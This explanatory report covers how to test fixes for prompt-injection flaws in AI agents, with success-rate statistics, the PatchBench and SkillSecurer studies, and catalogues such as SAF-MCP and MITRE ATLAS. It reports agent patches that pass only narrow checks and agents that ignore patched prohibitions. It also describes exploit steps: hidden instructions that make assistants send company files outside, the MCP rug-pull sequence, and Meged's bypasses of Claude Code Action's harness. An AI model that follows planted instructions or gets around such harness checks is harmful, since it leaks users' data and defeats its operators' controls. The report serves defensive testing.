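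An average success rate across scenarios can hide a vulnerability concentrated in one of them. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic reports a test of agents that operate a computer's screen and mouse. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With extended reasoning on and the additional safeguards off, 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%. All 15 were in one scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%. If the risk had been equal across scenarios, about nine of them would have had at least one success. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would greatly underestimate its risk if it relied on the average.

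Published results for repeated attempts show the same pattern. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a 2025 US government test in which researchers made 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security company Gray Swan for up to 100 attempts. Anthropic's card has newer figures from a Gray Swan benchmark built with the British and US governments' AI testing bodies. The last column below shows the result expected if attempts were independent and had one fixed success rate.

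| Model and source | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, NIST | 57% | 80% in 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | 38%; 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. In every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker, but less than the simple formula predicts. This is probably because some attacks work readily in some scenarios and almost never in others, where trying again helps little. The formula can also underestimate the benefit of repetition, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the next attempt.

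When no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate depends on how many attempts were independent. With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each. The Decoder reported this under the optimistic headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound is about 0.23%. If the ten attempts in a scenario mostly repeat one another, there are closer to 129 observations and the bound is about 2.3%. Both are good results, but neither proves that the problem is solved.

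Many developers do not publish enough for even this much analysis. In June 2026 VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for prompt injection, and Google published none.

### Fixes in code and fixes in the model

How many times a fix must be tested depends on what enforces it. Suppose the vendor adds a rule to the harness that holds any email to an outside address for the employee's approval once the assistant has read an outsider's document. The engineer can test this rule without the model by sending tool calls directly to the harness.

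| Outsider's document read? | Address | Employee approves? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Outside | No | Hold the email |
| Yes | Outside | Yes | Send |
| Yes | Colleague | Not asked | Send |
| No | Outside | Not asked | Send |

Ordinary code returns the same output for the same input, so an engineer can test each case once without needing a confidence bound.

Liang and colleagues found a case where AutoGPT checked only the first word of a command and then passed the whole line to the operating system. They conclude that such a check must apply to the operation that the software finally runs. For the office assistant, this means checking the addresses to which the mail server will deliver, because a mailing list may look internal but have outside members.

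The engineer should also repeat the full attack and count blocked emails as well as leaks. If the model tries to send the file in 13 of 40 attempts on the patched version and the harness holds all 13 emails, that is much better evidence than zero leaks alone, because the attack reached the new rule 13 times. If the model had never tried to send the file, the patch would have gone untested. An approval rule can still fail if an employee in a hurry approves the email without reading it.

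A fix through model training has no comparable boundary to test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its models before release so it could make them more robust. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) covers PIPETTE, a system that retrains agents to check whether each action serves the user's request. After the retraining, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen as known weak spots.

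Filters also lower the attack success rate without guaranteeing that any given attack will fail. In Anthropic's coding test, a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them reduced successful attacks on Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts, and scenarios with at least one success from 13 to four out of 40. Anthropic's strongest safeguards add a second model that can block dangerous tool calls. That model works at the tool boundary, but it is still a classifier and can misclassify a call, so a tester has to measure its error rate.

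Schneier (2026) says in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases, but that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general. If he is right, a vendor should put a rule in code wherever it can state one clearly, and use training and filters for the remaining decisions. OpenSSF similarly treats least privilege, meaning no more access than the task requires, as a requirement of an agent's architecture. The office assistant still has to write to suppliers, so some of its safety will depend on a measured rate.

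### Checking that the assistant still does its job

A patch that makes the assistant refuse every document would also produce zero leaks. Help Net Security reports a similar problem with PromptGuard, a filter that discards any email or document it flags. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent completed the user's real task only 16.19% of the time because it had lost the data it needed. After retraining with PIPETTE, the same small model completed 64.95% of tasks in a test without attacks, up from 61.86%.

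For the office assistant, the most useful ordinary tasks to test are those closest to what the new rule covers. For example, a genuine supplier document may ask the reader to return a signed form, and the employee may want the assistant to send it. The engineer should also repeat the original request with the attacker's document still in the folder, and check that the summary covers all five documents.

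Small losses are hard to detect because results on ordinary tasks also vary between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical variation on their 500 tasks, detecting a two-point change with 80% probability takes about nine full runs of each version, and a one-point change takes 36. Using the same tasks before and after the patch makes the comparison fairer, but one run of each version doesn't show how much a repeat would differ. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) explains that the usual test for paired results doesn't measure this variation either, because it treats each outcome as fixed. The paper therefore reports repeat runs of both versions of its agents with one of the models.

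### Running the test after every change

A model upgrade can undo a fix that depends on the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's coding test, without the additional safeguards and with extended reasoning on, attacks succeeded in 0.31% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.45% against Claude Mythos 5. In the browser test, the rates were 0.93% and 29.7%. A company that switched from Sonnet to Mythos because the coding results were similar could have made attacks on its browser agent succeed about 30 times as often.

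The differences between developers are even wider. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan results in which attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%.

A change of settings is also a reason to rerun the test. Turning on extended reasoning lowered the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in the coding test but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test, so the browser result could not have been predicted from the coding result.

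The vendor can run the harness cases after every code change, since they take almost no time and should always pass. The number of full attack attempts depends on how small a regression the vendor wants to detect. Ten attempts a night would have a 97% chance of catching a return to the original 30% success rate, but only a 40% chance of catching a rise to 5%. With forty attempts, the chance of catching the smaller rise is 87%. The vendor could save runs of 300 attempts for a new model or a major release.

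If the fix works through training or filtering, the vendor also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. If 1% of attempts still cause a leak, a test of 40 attempts has a 33% chance of at least one leak even if nothing has got worse. One leak is therefore a reason to run a larger test before blaming the latest update. If the fix is instead a rule in code that should hold every such email, a single leak means that the rule is broken or the email bypassed it.

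## Why can a fix stop the published exploit and leave the flaw open?

The vendor's engineer could make every replay of the office-assistant exploit fail without repairing the flaw. For example, a new filter could reject any document that contains the finder's passage. The engineer could then make 300 attempts, receive no canary, and lower the upper bound on the leak rate to 1%. But that bound applies only to the finder's passage, and a supplier who words the same request differently could still exploit the flaw.

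### Blocking the text or removing the cause

The approval rule described earlier holds emails to outside recipients once the assistant has read an outsider's document. The rule doesn't depend on what the passage says, so rewording the passage won't get around it. But it covers only documents and email, so an attacker can still look for a route it misses. A broader rule would hold any action that sends company data outside once anything from outside has entered the model's input.

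| Change to the attack | Filter for the known passage | Approval for email after an outsider's document | Approval for all outgoing data after any outside content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Blocked | Held | Held |
| The attacker rewords the passage | Can leak | Held | Held |
| The passage is on a web page that the assistant reads | Can leak | Can leak | Held |
| The passage asks for a calendar invitation with the file attached | Can leak | Can leak | Held |

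A root cause is the condition that every variant of an exploit depends on, so removing it stops them all. For the office assistant, one candidate is that the model can't tell data from instructions, but nobody knows how to fix that. The vendor can address a different cause in the harness, which lets outside text determine where company files go.

Under the broader rule, an employee who writes to suppliers all day would see many more approval requests and might start approving them without reading them. A vendor could reasonably choose the email rule for that reason, as long as it doesn't then mark the whole flaw as fixed.

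### Patches that pass because the check is weak

The best measurements of this problem come from ordinary software. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that write patches for vulnerable C and C++ programs. It starts with SEC-bench, an existing set of 300 tasks that each supply a vulnerable program, a crash report and one input that triggers the crash. The agent passes if the patched program no longer crashes on that input. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks. The researchers doubted that result because the agent might have memorised the published patches and a single input is a weak check.

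One SEC-bench task concerns mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list, but a wrong number in the code meant that it sometimes didn't. When the program ran, mruby then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it shouldn't have. The developers corrected the compiler, while the agent added a check where the crash occurred. The published input no longer caused the crash, but similar inputs still caused the error in other routines. If the first argument was a real list, the program passed the new check and silently continued with the wrong data.

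In SEC-bench, 81% of Codex's patches changed a function named in the crash report. The figure was still 64% in the 92 tasks where the developers had made their repair elsewhere.

Shen and colleagues looked for memorisation by scoring how closely each patch matched the developers' original, ignoring comments and similar surface differences. They classed 22.0% of Codex's patches as probably memorised. The average across three agents was 25%, compared with 11% when the same models had no agent tools and saw only the vulnerable code. The score can't prove memorisation, since some flaws have only a few sensible repairs. A copied patch may be correct, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a flaw that nobody has patched yet.

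The researchers then built PatchBench, with 213 tasks from 32 projects. They kept only flaws that developers had repaired outside the functions in the crash report. To make memorised patches useless, they moved each flaw into a newer version of the same program and rewrote the code around it. They also checked every reference patch by hand, because official fixes can be wrong too. For one flaw in the graphics library Skia, the recorded fix had only changed how the test program interpreted its input.

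A PatchBench patch must stop the original input and a set of variants. Automated search tools produced the variants by altering inputs and keeping those that crashed the program through the same flaw. The more targeted of two searches found a median of 33 new variants per flaw. On harmless inputs, the patched program must give the same output as the reference version without introducing new memory errors. It must also pass the project's own tests.

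| Agent | Stops the original input | Stops all the variants | Preserves ordinary function | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |

The average for all 11 agents fell from 83.1% on the original input to 45.3% across all checks. Checking only the original input also misranked the agents. It made OpenHands with GPT-5 look far better than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the GPT-5 version solved slightly fewer tasks.

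The stricter checks account for all of Codex's fall from 97.2% to 59.2%. Memorisation can't explain it, because both figures come from grading the same patches and the similarity score flagged none of them. The 59.2% is not a corrected score for SEC-bench, since PatchBench deliberately selected flaws that are harder to locate.

Going by the percentages, about 207 of Codex's patches stopped the original input. Of these, 33 failed on a variant, and another 48 stopped every variant but failed a check on ordinary function. Shen and colleagues reviewed the 18 of those 48 that failed only the comparison of outputs, and found that none had fixed the vulnerability. The programs no longer crashed, but they still produced wrong results.

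The most common mistake, in 41 of the 81 failures, was adding a narrow check near the crash. Other agents deleted too much code. Buttercup, a system built for a US government patching competition, stopped an overflow in the network tool nDPI by removing the code that extracted information about encrypted connections. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task improved Codex only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

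Even PatchBench misses some bad patches. A manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the root cause in place. The search tools generated their variants from the vulnerable program, so the variants didn't target weaknesses in any particular patch. The output comparison also needs a known good fix, which an engineer fixing a new flaw doesn't have. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing with the vulnerable version instead, although a correct patch may deliberately change some of that version's behaviour.

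### When the patch is an instruction

A patch for an agent may be a sentence that the model is supposed to follow. This is common for skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and settings that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds and patches weaknesses in skills.

SkillSecurer's patching agent reads the whole skill without running it and quotes the text behind each problem it reports. The system discards any finding whose quotation doesn't appear in the skill. In a second pass, the agent proposes minimal changes that should remove the risks and leave the legitimate instructions alone.

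To test this, the researchers had another agent plant nine types of attack in 20 apparently harmless skills and record exactly what it added. They combined the resulting 180 cases with 165 from an existing collection, Skill-Inject. SkillSecurer, using Claude Sonnet 5, located all 345 planted attacks. Cisco's Skill Scanner, using the same model, flagged every Skill-Inject case but identified the planted attack in only about 79% of them. In the remaining cases, an engineer who fixed only what the scanner reported could have left the attack in place.

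Mecca and colleagues scanned 954 popular public skills and flagged 168. Three reviewers examined a sample of 100 findings, and a majority confirmed 84. Of those, 75 had complete patches, and the reviewers judged 65 effective. The weaker patches removed only part of the risk, relied on instructions that nothing enforced, or restricted the skill too much.

The researchers tested five flagged skills live, running each with six models. They placed the attacks in outside material that the skills were meant to read, such as web pages and support tickets, and counted a success only if they could independently verify a side effect. The exploits worked in 13 of 30 runs before patching and in three afterwards.

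In all three remaining successes, the patch's instructions had no effect on the agent's actions. One patch told the agent to show the user a warning and wait for agreement, but DeepSeek V4 Flash ran the script immediately. Another prohibited the agent from forwarding a login code, but only in the skill's troubleshooting section. Two models went straight from loading the skill to publishing, and neither mentioned the prohibition in its transcript. Moving the prohibition into the publishing steps might have helped, while a harness that blocked the agent from sending the code would not have depended on the model reading the prohibition.

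These numbers are small and agents' behaviour varies between runs, so the drop from three successes to one for the skill with the ignored warning could be partly chance. For another skill, the exploit had failed with all six models before the patch, so six more failures afterwards are almost no evidence of whether the patch works. The re-test also appears to have used the original exploits, not new ones written against the patched skills. Mecca and colleagues acknowledge that their automated review of patches can't establish that a skill still does its job.

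### Successive fixes to Claude Code Action

Meged's work at Novee Security involved an attacker who did respond to each patch. Claude Code Action runs Anthropic's coding agent automatically on GitHub, where it can read bug reports and proposed changes from strangers. Meged tested it in Anthropic's own repository with the default settings. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes three flaws, each of which Meged found after Anthropic had patched the one before:

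1. The harness put commands through 23 security checks. It accepted part of one command as harmless text, but the program that received the command used that part to choose what code to run.
2. Anthropic removed the agent's access to the command line. Meged then extracted secrets through reading operations that the harness approved automatically.
3. After the next patch, he extracted data through requests to an outside website that the harness had approved in advance.

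INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes the last flaw to the harness approving the entire website, including pages an attacker could control. Requests to those pages skipped both the permission prompt and any limits the customer had placed on the agent's tools.

Meged told Help Net Security that Anthropic's fixes weren't lazy and that each one closed the specific hole. But each patch also changed what counted as safe, and he used that change to work out where to look next. In his view, the underlying problem is that the harness decides early that something is safe, and later components rely on that decision where it no longer holds. For example, a command that only reads a file is safe until the harness publishes its output. He wants harnesses to check again when the result is used, and he worries that paying a bounty for each bypass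 encourages vendors to treat each one as an isolated bug.

Other researchers' findings give his reading some support. Microsoft (2026) found that the same product could remove secrets from the environment of command-line programs but didn't apply equivalent protection to its file-reading tool, which could therefore read the key to the customer's Anthropic account. The protection covered one route to the secret and left another open, as an email rule leaves the office assistant's calendar open. The Hacker News (2026) reports another flaw in the product that let an attacker take over vulnerable public repositories by opening a single GitHub issue. Anthropic fixed the core bypass within four days of the researcher's report in January, but hardening continued through the spring.

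Still, close scrutiny of any popular product will turn up a series of bugs, and some may have little in common. Anthropic's notice is narrower than Meged's account. The text in GitLab's advisory database describes the website flaw and includes thanks to Novee and an instruction for users who update manually to install the latest version. INCIBE lists the flaw's severity as medium.

Google made a more general change after Meged reported a related problem in its coding agent, Gemini CLI. It changed how the agent decides whether to trust a folder when no person is present. In its notice, included in GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Google warns that this may break existing workflows. That risk is a practical reason for vendors to prefer narrow patches, even when they understand the wider problem.

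Meged found that one stage of an automated workflow in OpenAI's Codex could leave instructions in a file that a later, more privileged stage trusted. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as an untrusted input. Witts writes that vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities, while Underhill reports the researchers' warning that organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed. Both can be true, because fixing OpenAI's repository doesn't change the workflows its customers run.

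### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

The security company Radware found a similar sequence in ChatGPT. In September 2025 it published ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can search the web and a user's connected accounts. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent send private information from the inbox to an outside server through a web request. The request came from OpenAI's systems, so the victim's employer could not see it on its own network. OpenAI had fixed the reported attack before Radware published it.

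The fix restricted how ChatGPT could construct web addresses. In January 2026 Radware published ZombieAgent, which extracted information without constructing any. It could also use ChatGPT's memory to continue the attack in later conversations. OpenAI had again fixed the reported route before publication. The address restriction had blocked one way of encoding the data, but untrusted text could still influence what the agent read and what it requested from outside.

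### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Meged and Radware could study the fix before choosing their next move, which a replay test doesn't allow. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when attackers have that advantage against 12 published defences, which are meant to stop prompt injection and attempts to make models break their safety rules. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, success rates exceeded 90% against most of them.

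In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries a candidate, observes how the defended system responds, keeps whatever got closer to the goal and tries again. The researchers automated this in several ways and also used human testers. A fixed collection of attacks can't adapt to the defense in this way. If developers tune a filter until it blocks every item in the collection, the score mostly reflects how well the filter fits those items. Even a hundred variants can have this weakness if the same people use them both to develop the fix and to evaluate it.

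A real attacker may succeed less than 90% of the time, because a researcher may have more attempts, better feedback and more computing power than a supplier who uploads a document and hopes to receive an email. The result still shows that a low success rate for old attacks can't be used to estimate security against new ones.

Some later defences were tested more rigorously. In the PIPETTE tests described earlier, attackers who kept rewriting their text could succeed far more often than off-the-shelf attacks did. The two results cover different sets of tasks, so the rewriting may not explain the whole gap. But a vendor that published only the off-the-shelf result would give customers a poor idea of what a persistent attacker could do.

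### What a fix test needs besides replay

For the office assistant, the engineer should write down the root cause before testing the patch. "The assistant obeys the passage on page 2" is too narrow a description. A more useful one is "text from outside the company can make the assistant send a company file to an outsider without the employee choosing to send it." This identifies the untrusted source, the decision it can influence and the resulting harm, so a tester can vary each in turn.

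The tester might reword the passage, move it to a web page, ask for a different file or use the calendar instead of email. Another variant could leave an instruction in the assistant's memory during one conversation and rely on it in the next. As with the original exploit, the tester should first confirm that each variant works on the vulnerable version. The vendor should withhold some variants from the people writing the fix, then give a tester the finished patch and a fixed amount of time to get around it.

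The check that the assistant still works normally should examine results in detail, as PatchBench does. Suppose the patch removes suspicious sentences from supplier documents before the model reads them. The assistant may still summarise all five documents but omit a genuine request to return a signed form by Friday. The patch would pass a test that only counts summaries. The engineer should check that the summaries include the facts the employee needs, and that legitimate emails reach the right people with the right attachments.

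If the calendar variant still leaks the file, adding that passage to a filter would repeat the original mistake. The engineer should instead ask why the rule covered email but not invitations, then check every other tool that can send data outside the company.

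## How do public catalogues describe attack techniques and link them to mitigations?

An engineer checking every tool that can send data out of the office assistant will miss some routes. Public catalogues of attack techniques can supply some of these, and they link many techniques to defences. But the catalogues differ in what counts as one entry and how much evidence it needs, and a link between two catalogues can mean much less than it appears to.

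### How SAF-MCP describes a technique

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A tool server offers tools, each with a definition that contains its name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it accepts. The harness fetches the definitions and gives them to the model, which relies on them to choose a tool and decide what to send it.

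SAF-MCP, formerly SAFE-MCP, catalogues attacks on this arrangement. The old name stood for Security Analysis Framework for Evaluation of Model Context Protocol, according to *Tech Talk*, an announcement of an event about OpenSSF's AI and machine-learning security working group. OpenSSF invites anyone to comment on the catalogue or contribute new techniques through its public repository.

*SAFE-MCP Community Recap* (2025) traces the project to the lack of an authoritative baseline that a head of security could consult when deciding whether the company could safely deploy MCP. The project aimed to provide that baseline as a checklist, so that customers could ask whether a product was "SAFE-MCP compliant". A list of techniques isn't enough for this, because a compliance test also has to define what a product must do to pass.

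The catalogue takes its division into tactics and techniques from ATT&CK. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as keeping access to a system, and a technique is a way to achieve it. *SAFE-T1201*, a set of slides on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, shows the opening of one entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | MCP Rug Pull Attack |
| Tactic | Persistence (ATK-TA0003) |
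| Technique identifier | SAFE-T1201 |
| Severity | High |
| First observed | April 2025, by Invariant Labs |
| Last updated | 15 January 2025 |

The tactic code reuses ATT&CK's number for persistence, so a security team can file the entry with conventional attacks that have the same aim. The technique number has a different meaning in ATT&CK, where T1201 is a method of finding out an organisation's password rules, so anyone who drops the prefix will find an unrelated entry. The project's change of name also turned SAFE-T1201 into SAF-T1201, and a search for one form can miss the other.

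The entry's last-updated date is three months before the attack was first observed, so at least one date is wrong. The error is small, but people use the last-updated field to judge whether an entry is current, and a simple automated check would catch it. The "High" severity rating also needs care because it describes the technique in general, while the harm to a particular company depends on what its agent can read and send.

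### SAF-T1201 from approval to leak

In a rug pull, someone offers a harmless tool, waits for users to approve it and then changes it. Suppose the company adds a third-party currency converter to the office assistant.

1. The converter's server supplies an honest definition, and an administrator approves the tool.
2. The converter works normally for several weeks.
3. The server's operator changes the description so that it directs the model to send company documents along with each amount.
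4. The harness fetches the new definition at the start of the next session. It recorded the administrator's approval under the tool's name, so it doesn't ask again.
5. An employee asks for a conversion, and the model sends the converter a company file.

The attack works only if the attacker controls the tool server, someone has approved the tool, and the harness accepts a changed definition without asking for approval again. The agent must also have access to something worth stealing. Nasser Ali Alzahrani, a researcher quoted by ReversingLabs, explains that MCP clients (the part of the harness that talks to tool servers) fetch definitions while the agent is running, so after a change "the approval references a definition that no longer exists."

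The clearest sign of a rug pull is a difference between the tool definition someone approved and the one now in use. But trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* warns that most clients don't record the data needed for this comparison by default. A server can also label its tool as read-only, but the June 2025 version of the MCP standard requires clients to distrust such labels unless they come from a trusted server. That rule would not help with the converter, because the attacker was waiting for the administrator to trust its server and approve the tool.

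*What is a Rug Pull Attack in MCP?*, by the security training company Practical DevSecOps, recommends pinning each server to an exact version and content hash (a fingerprint of its contents). It also recommends comparing every update with the previous version before loading it, and requiring fresh approval when a description, command or capability changes. PolicyLayer cites a research proposal to sign tool definitions cryptographically and make each version unchangeable.

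Fresh approval would help more than a signature in the converter's case. A signature shows who issued a definition, and the malicious update does come from the converter's operator. Fresh approval could let the administrator notice that a currency tool now requests documents, provided the approval window shows both the old and new text.

The technique has no exact counterpart in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The closest match is *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, which covers attackers who keep their influence over an agent by altering a tool it already uses. However, that entry describes an outsider compromising a benign tool, whereas the SAF-MCP entry describes an attacker who supplied the tool. ATLAS also has entries for two related steps, publishing a malicious tool (*Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*) and the victim using one (*Poisoned AI Agent Tool*). The converter was harmless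 when its operator published it, so the publishing entry fits only after the update.

As of April 2026, PolicyLayer's author had found a working demonstration by Invariant Labs but no publicly named victim of a rug pull in production. The author excludes postmark-mcp, a well-known malicious package, because it was already compromised when users first installed it. A closely related flaw in the coding tool Cursor has a CVE identifier, CVE-2025-54136. Cursor asked for approval of a configuration entry once, then ran whatever command later appeared under that entry. There is good evidence that products can have this weakness, but much less evidence that criminals have profited from it.

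### Testing whether a technique is covered

A team can test its own agent for this weakness without a malicious server. The team connects a harmless tool from a server it controls, approves the tool and then changes one thing at a time.

| Change after approval | Correct result | Does a hash of the definition catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | The tool runs without a new request for approval | There is nothing to catch |
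| New wording in the description | The harness holds the tool until someone approves the new text | Yes |
| An additional input | The harness holds the tool until someone approves the new input | Yes, if the hash includes the inputs |
| New wording in the middle of a session | The harness holds the next call | Only if the harness checks again before the call |
| The definition stays the same, but the server forwards what it receives to another address | The tool never receives data it doesn't need | No |

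The last row is easy to forget because the phrase "tool definition" draws attention to the text. ITU's description of the technique also includes server-side updates and delayed triggers, neither of which has to alter the definition. If the tool runs on the company's own computer, pinning the whole package covers its code as well. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the company can't see the code, so it has to limit what the agent may send there.

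The tester should check the text that reached the model as well as the screen, because a faulty harness might give the model the new description before opening the approval window. For detection, the tester should check that the log contains both versions of the definition and that the change produces an alert. These are checks on ordinary code, so one run per case is usually enough, as with the approval rule for outside email.

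Recording the results in separate rows is more useful than putting a single tick beside SAF-T1201. A harness that checks definitions only at the start of each session would pass the second and third rows and fail the fourth, yet a team could easily mark the technique as covered. ATT&CK heatmaps, which teams colour in to show which techniques they can detect, have a similar weakness. MITRE's Summiting the Pyramid project addresses it by also measuring the depth and quality of that detection.

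### What the other catalogues count as an entry

**MITRE ATLAS** has separate entries for techniques, mitigations and case studies. A technique describes one thing an attacker does, while a case study describes an incident or demonstration. In September 2025 MITRE added a maturity field, which is the clearest published standard of evidence among these catalogues. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

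- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Based on PolicyLayer's evidence, a rug pull would count as demonstrated. The levels measure how close a technique has come to real use, not how often it succeeds. A single clumsy attack by a criminal could therefore put a technique at the top level, above one at the bottom that works nearly every time in the laboratory.

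The September release of MITRE ATLAS had 66 techniques and 26 mitigations. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* puts the November 2025 version at 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies. The catalogue has grown since then, and Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that it now has monthly releases. The project they describe added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques with help from 16 organisations, including Microsoft and several banks and security companies. Outsiders can also submit techniques, mitigations and case studies.

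MITRE also uses the catalogue to analyse incidents. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous supervision, and drew the techniques as a sequence. It then looked for chokepoints, which are techniques attackers rely on, so blocking them could be an effective defence.

**The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications** has broader entries. Each of its ten categories, ASI01 to ASI10, is a kind of risk that can include many techniques. OWASP volunteers maintain the list with an expert review board that includes people from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project, says in *Agentic Security* (2026) that the list is based on real incidents combined with expert views.

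The evidence behind the ten categories is uneven. In their launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario say that the risks are not theoretical, but they name an incident for only six. They name none for identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures or the exploitation of human trust. These may well be serious risks, and a designer would be unwise to wait for a disaster before considering them. But a company that wants to know what attackers do most often shouldn't treat all ten categories as equally well documented.

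OWASP keeps a separate tracker of exploits and incidents, which links each case to the agentic categories and to outside analysis. Each entry covers one event, which can have several categories. Anyone can propose an addition on GitHub. In May 2026, GitHub user ppcvote (2026) submitted three cases and pointed out that every existing entry concerned developer tools or general-purpose agents, with none on agents that move cryptocurrency. This may be because attacks on cryptocurrency agents are rare, or because the tracker's contributors mostly work with coding tools.

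Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP's 2025 review of agent security listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition lists CVEs, vendor notices and reports of breaches. In one incident, a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models, was available for three hours in March 2026 and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. That figure measures exposure, since some downloads come from automated systems and one organisation may account for many.

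The Coalition for Secure AI (**CoSAI**), an industry group, organises its paper around a threat model for MCP (CoSAI, 2026). It separates threats specific to the protocol from existing threats that MCP puts in a new context. This distinction helps in assigning repairs. Addressing changed tool definitions requires changing how MCP clients handle approval, while a tool server with no login needs the same repair as any other server without one.

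**MCP-38** is a research taxonomy with 38 categories of threat to MCP. To build it, researchers broke the protocol into parts, compared other frameworks, studied real incidents and grouped the threats by where a developer could fix them (*MCP-38 Threat Taxonomy*, 2026). They linked every category to both OWASP lists and to STRIDE, an older scheme that sorts threats into types such as impersonation, tampering and information disclosure.

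The MCP-38 paper claims that earlier work doesn't adequately cover several threats, including poisoned tool descriptions and indirect prompt injection. This seems too strong for indirect prompt injection, because OWASP's 2025 list for language models already names it within its first category. MCP-38 may describe more precisely how it happens in MCP, but that would only add detail about a threat OWASP had already listed.

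| Catalogue | What one entry is | Evidence behind an entry | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAF-MCP | An attack technique against MCP | SAFE-T1201 names the discoverer and month of first observation | OpenSSF contributors |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique, mitigation or case study | Techniques have one of three evidence levels | MITRE, with industry partners and public submissions |
| OWASP agentic list | A broad category of risk | Incidents and expert judgement; six categories have a named case in the announcement | OWASP volunteers and an expert review board |
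| OWASP tracker | An exploit or incident | Links to published analysis | OWASP, with public submissions |
| CoSAI | A threat, sorted by how specific it is to MCP | A threat model of the protocol | An industry coalition |
| MCP-38 | A category of threat to MCP | Analysis of the protocol, other frameworks and incidents | A research team |

NIST is working on a more general vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft taxonomy from November, classifies attacks by the type of machine learning involved, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This could make terms more consistent across the other catalogues, but it also gives them one more framework to map to.

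### One exploit under several headings

An attack on the GitHub tool for MCP shows how much a classification depends on what the classifier considers important. Sotiropoulos describes how the tool, which offers ordinary operations such as listing code repositories, can return text that an attacker has planted. The agent treats this text as guidance for its task and uses its own valid GitHub credentials to carry out further operations, which could leak data or delete a repository.

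OWASP files this case under supply-chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) and EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, under goal hijacking (ASI01). In the EchoLeak variant Sotiropoulos describes, an email contains hidden instructions, and when the user asks for a summary, the agent sends earlier messages and attachments to an outsider. In both attacks, outside text leads an agent to misuse its legitimate access. The main difference is that the text arrives through an MCP tool in the first case and by email in EchoLeak.

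Of the following classifications of the GitHub case, only ASI04 comes from the framework's maintainers. The others follow from the published names and definitions.

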